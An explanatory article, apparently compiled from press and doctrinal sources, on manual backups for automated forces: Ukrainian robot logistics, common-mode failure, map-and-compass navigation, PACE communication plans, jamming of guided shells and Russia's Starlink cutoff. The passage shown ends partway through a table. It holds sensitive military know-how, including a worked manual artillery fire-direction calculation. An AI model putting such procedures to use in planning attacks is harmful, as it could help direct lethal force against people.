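# Human and analog backups for automated militaries and police

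## What fallback capacity is and how far force is already automated

Armies and police forces now use networked software, drones and robots for much of their work, including finding people, choosing where to send units, carrying supplies and, in some places, firing weapons. An **automated force** is a military or police unit that depends on such systems to sense, decide or use force. The term covers robots that soldiers steer from several kilometres away as well as robots that steer themselves, since a software fault can stop either kind.

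**Fallback capacity** means the trained people, written procedures and non-networked equipment that can do a job when the automated system fails.

### People, procedures and equipment

For example, when a shop's internet connection drops, its card terminal stops working. The cashier opens a drawer of change, follows the manager's written instruction to take cash only, and writes receipts in a paper book. The queue moves slowly and customers without cash leave, but the shop stays open. It is in **degraded mode**, meaning that it continues to operate with some systems lost, usually more slowly and less accurately.

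The shop needs all three parts of its backup. Without change in the drawer, even a competent cashier cannot help anyone. Even with a full drawer, a cashier who has never counted change by hand will make mistakes, and the till will end up closed. Without a written rule on whether staff may accept cash, they wait for the manager, whose phone may use the same dead connection.

Military units depend on the same combination. Delyurman (2026), in *Inside Operation Vivaldi*, describes four Ukrainian drone operators who share a dugout less than 10 km from the contested strip between the armies. Each can assemble the aircraft, prepare it for launch, navigate and fly the strike, so the crew can lose a man and keep working. But it cannot work without aircraft, and on the night she describes, the men had to wait for their commander to bring a new batch by car.

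### Robots at the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives the best measure of how far automation has gone, because units there use robots under fire every day and the government publishes some of the counts. Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded 31,398 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). Staff at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, verify the missions. The ministry ties the count to a scheme that awards units points, which gives them a reason to log every trip, so part of the rise may be better record-keeping. Much of it must be real, though, because the number of units with ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves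 ground robots from testing to combat* (2026), and production grew 488% during 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* by CEPA, a Washington policy institute.

A count of trips does not show what share of supplies robots carry. The most widely cited figure for that share, about 80%, is an officer's estimate. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the 125th Separate Heavy Mechanized Brigade, gave it for the Third Army Corps when he spoke to the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Other units report similar numbers. Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi of the 28th Mechanized Brigade put the share at 70% near the city of Kostiantynivka, in Euromaidan Press' *Modern war requires moving away from infantry warfare*. In December 2025, ground and aerial drones were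 making 50–80% of frontline deliveries for several brigades, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* (2025). The 80% figure is therefore plausible for a well-equipped corps, but it is weak evidence about the whole 1,200 km front. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants ground robots to eventually take over all frontline logistics, KRDO reported.

The manual way to resupply infantry, a soldier with a pack or a driver with a truck, hardly exists any more in the worst sectors. Kulykivskyi said that people can reach some of his positions safely only "one time in a hundred". The Kyiv Independent found that drones and ground robots have brought infantry positions almost all their food, water, fuel and ammunition since spring 2025, and that the posts commonly run short of food and water when Russian crews destroy those machines. The robots took over because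 the roads had already become too deadly for people.

Ukraine has also tried attacking with robots alone. The largest known attempt took place near Lyman, in Donetsk Oblast, in autumn 2026. The Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian positions, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen each carried two anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) reported that no Ukrainian infantry took part.

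Russian forces stopped the robots with small piloted attack drones and bombs dropped from the air. Both the count of 28 and the claim of a repulse come from Russian Telegram channels, which had reason to report a victory. But Axe (2026), writing for a Ukrainian outlet in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won. He expects the defeat to matter little, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later wave might get through. 24 Канал considers radio the bigger obstacle. Hills and vegetation block signals to a ground vehicle far more than to an aircraft, and jamming makes this worse, so larger attacks will need fibre-optic cable or robots that can drive themselves. 24 Канал's headline wrongly calls the assault the first of its kind in history. Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* dates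 the first documented all-robot assault to December 2024.

No soldiers followed the robots, so nobody could continue the attack once the drones had stopped them. The same corps had done better in the same sector a little earlier, in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive that ended in October 2026. It claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements. Robots with machine guns attacked Russian positions, and small groups of elite soldiers then advanced under the cover of drones and jamming, according to ta3's *Sci-fi vojna na východe Ukrajiny* (2026), a Slovak summary of Reuters reporting. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) gives most of the credit to the infantry. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground. The comparison is rough because Vivaldi lasted months and the 28-robot assault was a single attack. Christopher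 Tuck of King's College London called Vivaldi a local success that did not change the course of the war.

### Units without infantry

*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026), a Defense News article, quotes a commander in the 12th Azov Brigade's sector who described areas with "absolutely no Ukrainian infantry", where the defense relies on surveillance drones, artillery and minefields, and foot soldiers enter only for particular tasks. This is stronger evidence than the quote in the title, which comes from Ash, who runs medical and psychological support in the 28th Brigade's Flash battalion. Flash is an unmanned systems battalion, so it would have no infantry even in an army with plenty of soldiers, and no whole brigade claimed to have none.

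More often the infantry is still there, but thinly spread. Livingstone reports frontline units at 50–60% of their authorised strength, some as low as 30%, and sectors where at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 km. Kulykivskyi's brigade used to put two battalions on a kilometre of front. It now covers a section with one or two small dugouts, each holding two or three soldiers. Analysts estimate that Ukraine is short about 300,000 people overall, so much of this thinning comes from a lack of soldiers, though Kulykivskyi also defends it as the right way to fight.

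Officers and analysts disagree less than the headlines suggest about whether machines can replace these soldiers. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, land-warfare specialist Robert Tollast expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* makes the same point about clearing trenches. The best counterexample is a robot with a machine gun that held a position for 45 days in 2025, as its unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. Even that robot needed people to reload and service it every 48 hours, according to razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed*.

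Zinkevych's unit also says it has saved 6,000 lives. He reached that figure by counting the soldiers each mission would have needed without robots. Destroying a dugout, for example, would take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two explosive robots instead. The figure is an estimate of soldiers kept out of attacks, not of deaths avoided or posts eliminated.

Nearly all these machines still have a human driver, who controls them over a **data link**, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands and images between people and machines. Self-driving is only beginning. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian National Guard regiment ran its first autonomous supply mission, of 19 km, in October 2026. Katola's *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026) reports a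 longer run in December. A robot that can finish its route alone depends less on the radio and more on its software.

### Police drones

Other armies are moving the same way, and the United States Army has a new command for autonomous systems. Police forces have mostly automated watching and dispatching rather than the use of force. Police in Chula Vista, a Californian city near San Diego, have flown drones to emergency calls since 2018. A pilot launches the drone from a rooftop and flies it to the address, where it often arrives before the nearest patrol car. Officers on their way watch the video on their phones. New York's police started a similar programme in 2024.

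Chula Vista police can still fall back on sending an officer to drive to the address and look. Drones settle some calls alone, but officers go to the rest, so they use the manual method every day. A Ukrainian brigade that has sent no one on foot to a forward post for months lacks that recent practice.

### Why a backup must differ from what it backs up

Suppose the shop owner, after the bad afternoon, buys a second card terminal and plugs it into the same internet line. The next time the line drops, both terminals stop working. This is a **common-mode failure**, in which one cause disables many units at once because they share software, signals or suppliers.

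Last winter in Ukraine, for example, temperatures along the front fell to minus 20 °C, and the Defense News article describes cameras icing over, batteries dying in flight and short circuits grounding entire fleets. Spare drones of the same type were no help, because the cold had stopped them too. Satellite links carry a similar risk. Many of the drones and robots in Operation Vivaldi were controlled through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink network, according to Reuters reporting cited by EconoTimes. An outage could stop both the ground robots and the aircraft that might have done their work. Russian troops have already lost their access to Starlink.

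A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the main system fails on a given occasion with probability *p*, and the backup does too. Let β (beta) be the share of each system's failures that comes from a cause common to both. The common cause then strikes with probability β*p* and takes out both systems together. The other way to lose both is for each to fail for reasons of its own. That has probability (1−β)*p* for either system, and so ((1−β)*p*)² for the pair. Adding the two gives a close approximation:

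P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1−β)*p*)²

Reliability engineers know this as the beta-factor model. With *p* at 5%, it gives:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.02 | 0.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real force, but they show how much shared failures limit a backup. When half of all failures are common to both systems, the backup cuts the risk from 5% to 2.6%, and 2.5 points of that come from the shared cause. Making the backup itself more reliable can remove at most the remaining 0.1 points. When only 2% of failures are common, the same backup cuts the risk to about a fifteenth of the original 5%.

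The formula assumes that the backup is as reliable as the main system, but a manual method is usually less reliable. It can still be the better backup if it fails for different reasons. If a machine fails 5% of the time and a crew working by hand fails 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 5% × 20% = 1% of the time. That is less often than two such machines would fail together if they shared half their failures.

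On this reasoning, soldiers and police officers make a good backup for robots if they can work without the network. The infantry posts that depend on drone deliveries cannot, because jamming or grounding the fleet stops their supplies as well as the machines they are supposed to replace.

The formula also leaves out that people, unlike machines, may refuse an order, delay it or tell others about it. A ruler who needs them has to take that into account, and this limit on the ruler is the **human check**. An army that keeps human units as a backup may therefore keep the check as well, perhaps without intending to. This raises the questions of whether the backup works when the automated force fails and whether keeping it also restrains the ruler who commands both.

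## How troops navigate, communicate and fire without satellites or data links

To take over when a machine fails, soldiers must know a **manual method**, a way to do the task by hand without the computer, satellite signal or network their unit normally uses. Armies have manual methods for finding a position, passing a message and aiming a gun, most of them older than the systems they now back up.

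Troops are most likely to need backups because of **electronic warfare**, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an opponent through radio signals. GPS and other satellite navigation signals are easy to disrupt because they are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jammers drown them out with noise, and spoofers broadcast false signals that make receivers calculate the wrong position. Russian forces have disrupted GPS across Ukraine since 2022, according to the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*. Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial ships on one day in March 2026.

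### Map, compass and pace count

To navigate by hand, a soldier needs a starting point, a direction and a distance. The soldier reads the starting point off a paper military map, whose grid lines are usually 1 km apart. A six-figure coordinate locates a point to within 100 m. To find the direction, the soldier uses a protractor on the map to measure the azimuth, the angle clockwise from north to the destination. The soldier then follows that angle with a compass, after correcting for the difference between magnetic north, where the needle points, and the map's grid north. This difference is usually a few degrees. The U.S. Army's *How to Avoid Getting Lost*, a training aid on basic map reading, uses an example of 9 degrees.

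Soldiers measure distance by counting paces. The average person takes 116 paces to cover 100 m on level ground and about 148 across country. To keep count, a soldier can start with ten pebbles in the right pocket and move one to the left pocket every 100 m.

**Dead reckoning** means moving from a known point by direction and distance alone. The soldier sights along the compass at a distinctive tree or rock on the right line, walks to it and repeats the process from there. *Terrain Association*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, rates the technique as easy to learn and potentially very accurate over short distances. Over long ones, small errors add up. A soldier who follows a slightly wrong bearing misses by about:

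sideways miss ≈ distance walked × error in degrees ÷ 57.3

Each degree of error in a bearing puts a walker 17.5 m off line per kilometre. If a soldier walks 5 km on a bearing that is 3 degrees off and his pace count is 3% short, he ends up 262 m to one side and 150 m short. That is about 300 m from his destination, which he may never find in a dark wood.

A soldier can limit compass error by breaking up the route. Each time he reaches something he can identify on the map, such as a stream junction, he knows his position again and the error starts over from zero. The field manual recommends starting the last careful compass leg from a landmark no more than 500 m from the objective. Over that distance, a 3-degree error puts him only 26 m off course.

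If the destination lies on a road or river, the soldier can also deliberately aim about 10 degrees to the left of it, so that he knows to turn right when he reaches the road or river. After 3 km he arrives roughly 530 m to the left of the destination, and he is still on the left even if his compass work is 3 degrees off in either direction. If he aimed straight at the destination and missed, he would not know which way to search.

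Experienced soldiers mostly navigate by terrain association, comparing the hills, valleys and streams around them with the map as they walk. It is faster than dead reckoning, and soldiers notice mistakes early because the ground stops matching the map. But it is harder to teach and to remember.

A lost soldier can find his position from landmarks he can see, a technique called **resection**. He turns the map until its north matches the compass, then finds a water tower both on the map and in the distance. He lays a ruler through the tower's symbol so that it points at the real tower, and draws a line. He does the same with a second landmark, such as a road junction, and his position is where the lines cross. He can check the result with a third landmark. He can also use bearings. If the compass shows the tower at 190 degrees, he adds the 9-degree correction to get 199, subtracts 180 to get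 the direction from the tower back to him, and draws a line from the tower at 19 degrees. If he forgets the correction and the tower is 3 km away, the line passes about 470 m from his position.

These methods all require a paper map. A unit that keeps its maps only on tablets loses them when the batteries run out. Fog or smoke hides landmarks, but a compass still works. Two maps may use different datums (reference models of the Earth), so the same coordinates can mark places a hundred metres or more apart.

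### Stars at sea

The open sea has no landmarks, so navigators use the sun, moon, planets and stars. At any moment each star is directly above one point on the Earth, and a printed almanac gives the data for finding that point. The star appears one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) lower in the sky for every nautical mile (1.85 km) between the ship and that point. If a star is 60 degrees above the horizon, it is 30 degrees from overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle 1,800 nautical miles from the point beneath the star.

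Navigators need only the small piece of that circle near the ship, which is almost a straight line. *Sight Reduction*, a chapter of the US government's navigation handbook, sets out six steps for drawing it:

1. Measure the star's height above the horizon with a sextant and correct the reading for known errors.
2. Look up the star's position in the almanac for that exact time.
3. Choose an assumed position close to where the ship probably is.
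4. Find in a printed table how high the star would appear from the assumed position, and in what direction.
5. Compare the two heights. If the table gives 41°20′ and the sextant 41°32′, the ship is 12 nautical miles closer to the star's point than the assumed position is.
6. Measure that distance along the star's direction and draw a line across it at right angles.

The ship is somewhere on this line. A second star gives a second line, and the ship is where the two lines cross. Three lines usually form a small triangle, which sailors call a cocked hat.

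Kaplan, in *Determining the Position and Motion of a Vessel from Celestial Observations*, puts the error of a hand-held sextant at about one arcminute, or one nautical mile. An instructor quoted in Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015) put it at 1.5 miles for a skilled navigator, compared with a few feet for GPS. A sextant is therefore accurate enough for crossing an ocean but far too imprecise for entering a harbour or aiming a missile.

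The method needs a clear sky, a visible horizon and an accurate clock. The Earth turns one arcminute every four seconds, so a clock that is a minute wrong can put the calculated position off by 15 nautical miles. Currents push the ship between sights, and Kaplan warns of difficulties when hand-held sights are more than about half an hour apart. US Navy ships carry a program called STELLA that does the arithmetic, but the printed tables work without it. The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and restored it for ships' navigators in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that the British government now advises mariners to practise alternatives to GPS.

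### The PACE plan

Two units that lose contact can restore it only if both know which method to try next. American forces set the order beforehand in a **PACE plan** (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency). MITRE's *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (2026) describes the primary as the best and intended method, the alternate as common but not as good, the contingency as slower or less reliable but able to do the job, and the emergency method as the last resort. Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) gives a typical example: secure FM radio, then satellite calls, then high-frequency radio, and finally an infrared strobe light or a runner.

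Each fallback method takes more work than the one before it. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the example of an office that normally sends email. If staff have to telephone instead, the recipient must write the message down and type it in again. With the next fallback, the sender may have to write the message out and hand it to someone else to transmit.

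A good plan also sets when to switch, since otherwise one unit may be calling by satellite while the other is still listening to the radio. The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025), a sample plan for an Army division, has units check in every 15 minutes on the primary network and switch to satellite bursts if they miss two checks in a row. If the satellite link stays blocked for more than 45 minutes, they switch to Link-16, a military data radio network, or to masked mobile-phone connections. If satellite and Link-16 fail together, they go straight to the emergency method, which is high-frequency radio or a courier with a stamped or ink-signed paper order.

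Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the Army's I Corps, considers such step-by-step plans "dead". An enemy who jams several bands at once can defeat the first three methods before troops finish switching. He wants software that splits each message and sends the pieces over many routes simultaneously. That would remove the delay, but every route would depend on the same software. His criticism applies only to methods that use radio, because jamming doesn't affect messages carried by runners.

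In *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*, Bradley and Almanza, two officers of III Armored Corps, describe an exercise in the Californian desert in early 2024. A network component failed at corps headquarters, without any enemy jamming, and the corps lost voice and data links to its division for four days. They argue that many PACE plans put all four methods on what is effectively one network, so a single fault is likely to disable them all. Their own corps' plan for artillery data still has some of this weakness. It relies first on the Army's battlefield internet, then on satellite and mesh radios, then on high-frequency radio, and in an emergency on a software package that can't do the job until it is upgraded. Older Army doctrine paired radios with field telephones and runners, which could carry far less information but did not all fail for the same reason.

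### Wire, high-frequency radio, runners and silence

Field telephones are battery-powered handsets connected by a cable that soldiers unroll across the ground. In *Forget cutting edge, mismatched powers like Ukraine should look to the past*, RAND analyst Johnson points out that an enemy cannot jam the line and must physically tap it to listen in. Shelling easily cuts the cable, and someone then has to crawl along it to find the break, so it helps to lay several lines by different routes. Johnson also warns that a cable can lead enemy scouts to the headquarters at its end, and suggests laying decoy lines. Field telephones suit troops who stay in one place and are of little use to a column on the move.

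High-frequency radio can reach hundreds or thousands of kilometres without a satellite because the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to the ground. The atmosphere changes with the time of day, so signallers have to plan their frequencies in advance. The signal carries speech or short texts, and the enemy can jam it or use it to find the transmitter.

Runners are slow but hard to detect electronically. At 4 km an hour, the field manual's normal rate for a long march, a runner takes 90 minutes to carry a message 6 km, and the sender waits three hours for a reply. To reduce mistakes, the sample card limits runners to one-line orders with printed coordinates and has them log who handled each paper. Ukrainian units used runners and drivers early in the 2022 invasion.

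Radio silence, which armies call emissions control, means transmitting as little as possible. The reason, in McFarlane's words, is that "Emissions equals target." *Adapting to the Spectrum* (Mendenhall, Crenshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between hiding and commanding, since a silent headquarters can still listen but cannot give orders by radio. Many units compromise with short transmissions, and the sample card limits satellite messages to 30 seconds. Silence also complicates the PACE plan, because other units can't tell a deliberately silent unit from one whose radio has failed unless they know the schedule.

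| Method | Short message over 6 km | Capacity | Exposure to detection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield data network | Seconds | Maps, images, files | High if it uses radio | Jamming, software faults |
| Field telephone | Seconds, once troops have laid the wire | One conversation per line | Low, but the cable can be followed | Shelling, movement |
| High-frequency radio | Seconds, on a working frequency | Speech, short texts | High while transmitting | Jamming, atmospheric changes |
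| Runner | About 90 minutes on foot | Paper orders and sketches | No radio signal, but visible | Injury, getting lost |
| Radio silence | Not possible by radio | Listening only | Lowest | No reports or new orders by radio |

### A fire mission on paper

Artillery crews usually fire at targets they cannot see. An observer near the target reports its position, and a small team near the guns, called the fire direction centre, works out how to aim. The US Army has software for this called AFATDS, but three or four people can also do it by hand with a chart and a printed table. The Army's artillery school has gone back to teaching the manual method.

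Gunners measure angles in mils, of which a circle has 6,400. One mil spans about 1 m at a distance of 1,000 m, which makes the arithmetic simple:

width in metres ≈ angle in mils × distance in kilometres

The range, height and elevation figures below come from a sample form for a 155 mm battery in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery*. The observer's report is hypothetical.

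One soldier pins the target's position on the firing chart, a gridded sheet that also shows the guns. He uses a special protractor to read off the range, 4,500 m, and the direction. Spinning shells drift to the right, so the team turns the guns a few mils to the left.

Next, another soldier, whose job title is "computer", finds the elevation, which is the angle of the barrel above the horizontal. For this range and propellant charge it is 232 mils. The firing table assumes standard conditions, including air at 59°F (15°C), no wind, and the gun and target at the same height, so the team must correct for anything that differs.

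Here the target is 4.5 km away and 40 m higher than the guns, which is an angle of 40 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 9 mils by the mil formula. The guns therefore fire at 232 + 9 = 241 mils.

The observer, who is 3 km from the target and looking in the same direction as the guns, sees the first shell burst 20 mils to the left of the target, which is 20 × 3 = 60 m. He judges that it also fell 140 m short, and asks for a shot 60 m to the right and 140 m farther. The chart now gives a range of 4,640 m, for which the elevation is 241 mils, or 250 with the height correction. At that range, 60 m is about 13 mils, so the crews turn the barrels 13 mils to the right and fire again.

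An extra 9 mils of elevation moved the shell's point of impact 140 m, or about 16 m per mil. If the computer had subtracted the height correction instead of adding it, the first shell would have landed about 280 m shorter. For the safety limits used on training ranges, the manual calls for two qualified people to do the calculation independently.

A practised crew can load as fast as before, but the team near the guns handles fewer missions at once and takes longer over each, since someone has to read, add and announce every correction. Hand calculation also makes it harder to allow for wind and temperature quickly, so crews may need more adjusting shots, and each one gives the enemy another chance to locate the guns. The team cannot start without the right printed table for its gun, shell and charge. The anti-tank shell in the manual's sample form also needs a separate booklet. Hand calculation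 cannot restore the accuracy that GPS-guided shells have lost to Russian jamming.

The observer still has to contact the guns. The sample card's fallback is a voice message in a fixed seven-line format, with the map datum given before the coordinates, and its last resort is a runner with a paper fire card. Even when a runner is used, the sample card calls for a Black Hornet, a palm-sized drone, to confirm the position. The drone blinks once if the position is accurate to within 50 m and twice to call off the shot. A battery that has lost its drones as well as its radios would need another way to check the position.

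### Orders that state the aim

An order that takes 90 minutes to arrive is based on information that is 90 minutes old. Suppose a commander writes to a lieutenant, "Take the north road and reach the bridge by six." If the north road turns out to be mined, she must either disobey or send a runner back and wait three hours. If the order says, "Hold the bridge until the ambulances have crossed," she can take another road, and she knows when she may leave. This is why the field manual defines a mission as the task and the reason for it, "but not how to do it". The sample card applies the same rule when communications are lost: a soldier who is unsure should act on the commander's intent, within set limits, and must first positively identify a target.

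Mendenhall and colleagues list such delegation as one reason Russian jamming achieved so little in 2022. Ukraine had let small units decide for themselves, so they could fire and move away before Russian guns fired back. But two units acting on their own judgement may collide or shoot at each other. Commanders limit this danger by agreeing boundaries and times beforehand. In the sample card, for example, aircraft and artillery can use the same airspace at different set times when nobody can direct them live.

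Delegation also makes it easier for soldiers to act as a check on orders. A lieutenant who is allowed to choose another road has more room to delay an order, or avoid carrying it out, than one who gets instructions every minute.

### Machines that navigate without GPS

Engineers have built substitutes for GPS that need no soldier. Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and add up these measurements to estimate how far it has moved. Nobody can jam them, but their estimates drift much faster than a soldier's dead reckoning. A constant acceleration error *b* causes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the estimate is off by about 18 m after one minute and almost 1.8 km after ten.

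Other systems correct the drift by comparing what a vehicle senses with a stored map. Catherine Mignone's Belfer Center paper describes three. Visual systems match camera images to stored pictures, as Tomahawk cruise missiles have done since 1986, but they fail in cloud or when the seasons change. Terrain systems compare the height of the ground with a stored model and work through cloud, though poorly over flat country. Magnetic systems use local variations in the Earth's field, but no public world map of these variations is detailed enough yet. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had navigated and landed aboard ships without GPS or a pilot, according to Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026).

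Mignone proposes combining all of these, so that each takes over when the one before it fails. To illustrate this, she simulated a drone flying 25 km across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under full cloud. The cameras did not find its position at any of the 44 checkpoints. Terrain matching found it at 31 and magnetic matching at 10, and at the other three the drone relied on inertial sensors alone. The median error was 21 m.

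She does not present this as a flight test, and it probably overstates how well the design would work. The simulation assumes that terrain matching succeeds about 78% of the time and magnetic matching 88%. If their failures were independent, both would fail only 22% × 12% ≈ 2.6% of the time. But an atoll is mostly water, which has no terrain to match, and magnetic maps are poor over most of the sea (Hamel 2026, *When GPS Goes Dark*). The two methods would therefore often fail together over open water.

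Hamel, who founded a company in this business, favours software that cross-checks many cheap sensors, partly because developers can update it without replacing hardware. But a faulty update could ground every drone that installs it. These systems protect well against jamming and are faster and more accurate than a soldier with a map, but unlike a map and compass, they offer little protection against a fault in the automated force's own software.

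Fog that blocks a drone's camera view also hides landmarks such as water towers from a soldier trying to fix his position, although he can still follow his compass and count his paces.

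## What Russian and Ukrainian forces fell back on when signals failed

Both armies in Ukraine have lost signals they relied on, sometimes because the enemy jammed them and sometimes because the company running the service switched it off. In a few cases people went back to doing the machines' work themselves, but more often soldiers found another way to connect the machines.

### Runners and field telephones

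Ukraine's army prepared for jamming before Russia invaded in February 2022. Denys Antipov, who led a platoon in the eastern Donbas region in 2015 and 2016, had to keep a Soviet field telephone, the TA-57, ready at all times in case everything else failed. The Soviet military introduced the phone in 1957. It is about the size of a shoebox, comes with several hundred metres of wire, and has a crank that the caller turns to ring the other end. Lieutenant Andriy Mikheychenko said the army was also considering couriers on motorcycles. *Ukraine's Old School Answers to Russia's Modern Electronic Warfare Weapons* (Peterson, 2022) reported both accounts 17 days before the invasion.

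Russian jamming was most effective early in the battle for Kyiv. Where it cut off Ukrainian radios, units sent runners and dispatch riders instead, according to TWZ's *Russia's Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine*. Many units did not have to, because Russian jammers got stuck in traffic on the way to Kyiv, interfered with Russia's own radios and had little effect on the SINCGARS radios that the United States had supplied. TWZ does not report how many units used runners or how long deliveries took, so the 2022 fighting is good evidence that the method was available but not that it could have served a whole army for weeks.

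In 2023 a mortar team of Ukraine's 28th Brigade used an old telephone whenever it was about to fire, according to BBC News' *Ukraine war*, because Russian equipment could detect and intercept its smartphones and tablets. The telephone had become the team's normal method for this job, so the team practised it every day.

The front in 2026 is so thinly held that a few hundred metres of wire may not reach anyone. The 28th Brigade now covers its section with only one or two dugouts.

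### Unguided shells

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to coordinates programmed in before firing. Jamming makes it likely to miss.

There are two sets of figures for its decline. The Washington Post obtained one in confidential Ukrainian assessments, which are based on direct observation of where shells landed and also cover two kinds of guided bomb. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress the other in March 2024, according to Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024).

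| Weapon | Hit rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur (Ukrainian assessments) | Over 50% | Early 2023 |
| Excalibur (Ukrainian assessments) | Under 10% | Some months later |
| Excalibur (Patt) | 70% | First use in Ukraine |
| Excalibur (Patt) | 6% | Six weeks later |
| JDAM bomb | Over 60% | Much of 2023, with a low in July |
| GBU-39 bomb | Nearly 90% | After November 2023 |

The two sources disagree about how well Excalibur worked at first and how quickly it got worse, but both put the later hit rate below 10%. The later rate is uncertain because Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the study and observers did not see many of them land. Still, the drop was large, since a battery needs about 1.4 shells per hit at a 70% hit rate and about 17 at 6%.

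Gunners went back to ordinary shells, which have no receiver to jam. Most had done so before the United States stopped delivering Excalibur guided shells in late 2023. They switched partly because each guided shell needed extra calculation and programming, which took time. The change was probably easy, since ordinary shells were already the standard ammunition for the same guns. But crews firing ordinary shells usually need several shots to correct their aim. Neither source includes a hit rate for ordinary shells, so it is unclear how much accuracy the gunners lost.

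In January 2024 Ukraine's military command also asked for unguided M26 rockets for its launchers. These scatter small bomblets over a wide area, so they can hit a target even when the aim is off. Kyiv still considered its guided rockets effective, but jamming could push them 15 m or more off target. One official said a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge would land in the water if it missed by 10 m.

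Other weapons relied on better guidance. JDAM bombs began missing by 20 m to more than a kilometre within weeks of their introduction in February 2023, and improved guidance systems arrived that May. British Storm Shadow missiles resisted jamming better because they also use two other navigation systems, including terrain matching.

### Drones on a cable

Ukrainian and Russian engineers got around jamming without returning to older weapons. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies. The thread carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam or locate. These drones appeared in 2024, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. Jamming still hampers ground robots that run on radio, so the study goes too far in saying that fibre-optic drones made the contest between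 drones and jammers "obsolete". The same study also describes electronic warfare as a continuous contest. A fibre-optic drone can fly no farther than its thread, which can snag or break.

Field telephones and fibre-optic drones both replace radio with a cable, but only the telephone lets people do the work without a drone, by talking to each other. A mortar crew with a telephone can keep firing if its drones fail. A fibre-optic drone protects a unit against jamming, but the cold that grounded whole drone fleets last winter would probably ground it too.

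### How Russia lost Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, uses thousands of satellites in low orbit and a dish small enough to carry. It is hard to jam, partly because the dish points at the sky while most jammers transmit along the ground. SpaceX does not offer the service in Russia, but Russian units obtained terminals through companies in third countries and activated them in other people's names. Some soldiers mounted terminals on horses. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko as saying that almost all Russian coordination at the front relied on Starlink by the end of 2025.

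Russian crews also fitted terminals to attack drones, which let pilots steer them by live video toward targets 50 to 250 km behind the front. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. Ukraine then asked SpaceX to act, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

Accounts date the cut-off differently. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) gives 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, gives 5 February. Most of the difference probably arises because there were two measures. By 31 January, terminals moving faster than 90 km/h lost their signal, which would stop a fast drone but not a dish on the ground. On 2 February Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "whitelist",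 under which only registered terminals would keep working. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown* (2026), an officer of the 12th Azov Brigade said that Russian terminals failed along almost the entire front from the evening of 4 February.

Russian units could not prevent the cutoff by hiding their dishes or changing frequency, because one list of approved terminals controlled the connections for everything from drones to the video feeds at headquarters. This was a clear case of common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables many systems at once.

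### What Russian units used instead

Russian troops still had ways to communicate. The table combines details from The Insider, Euromaidan Press and BBC News.

| Replacement | What it offered | Main weakness | What kind of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice radio | Speech, up to 10–15 km without a repeater | Ukrainians listened in | People pass on what they see |
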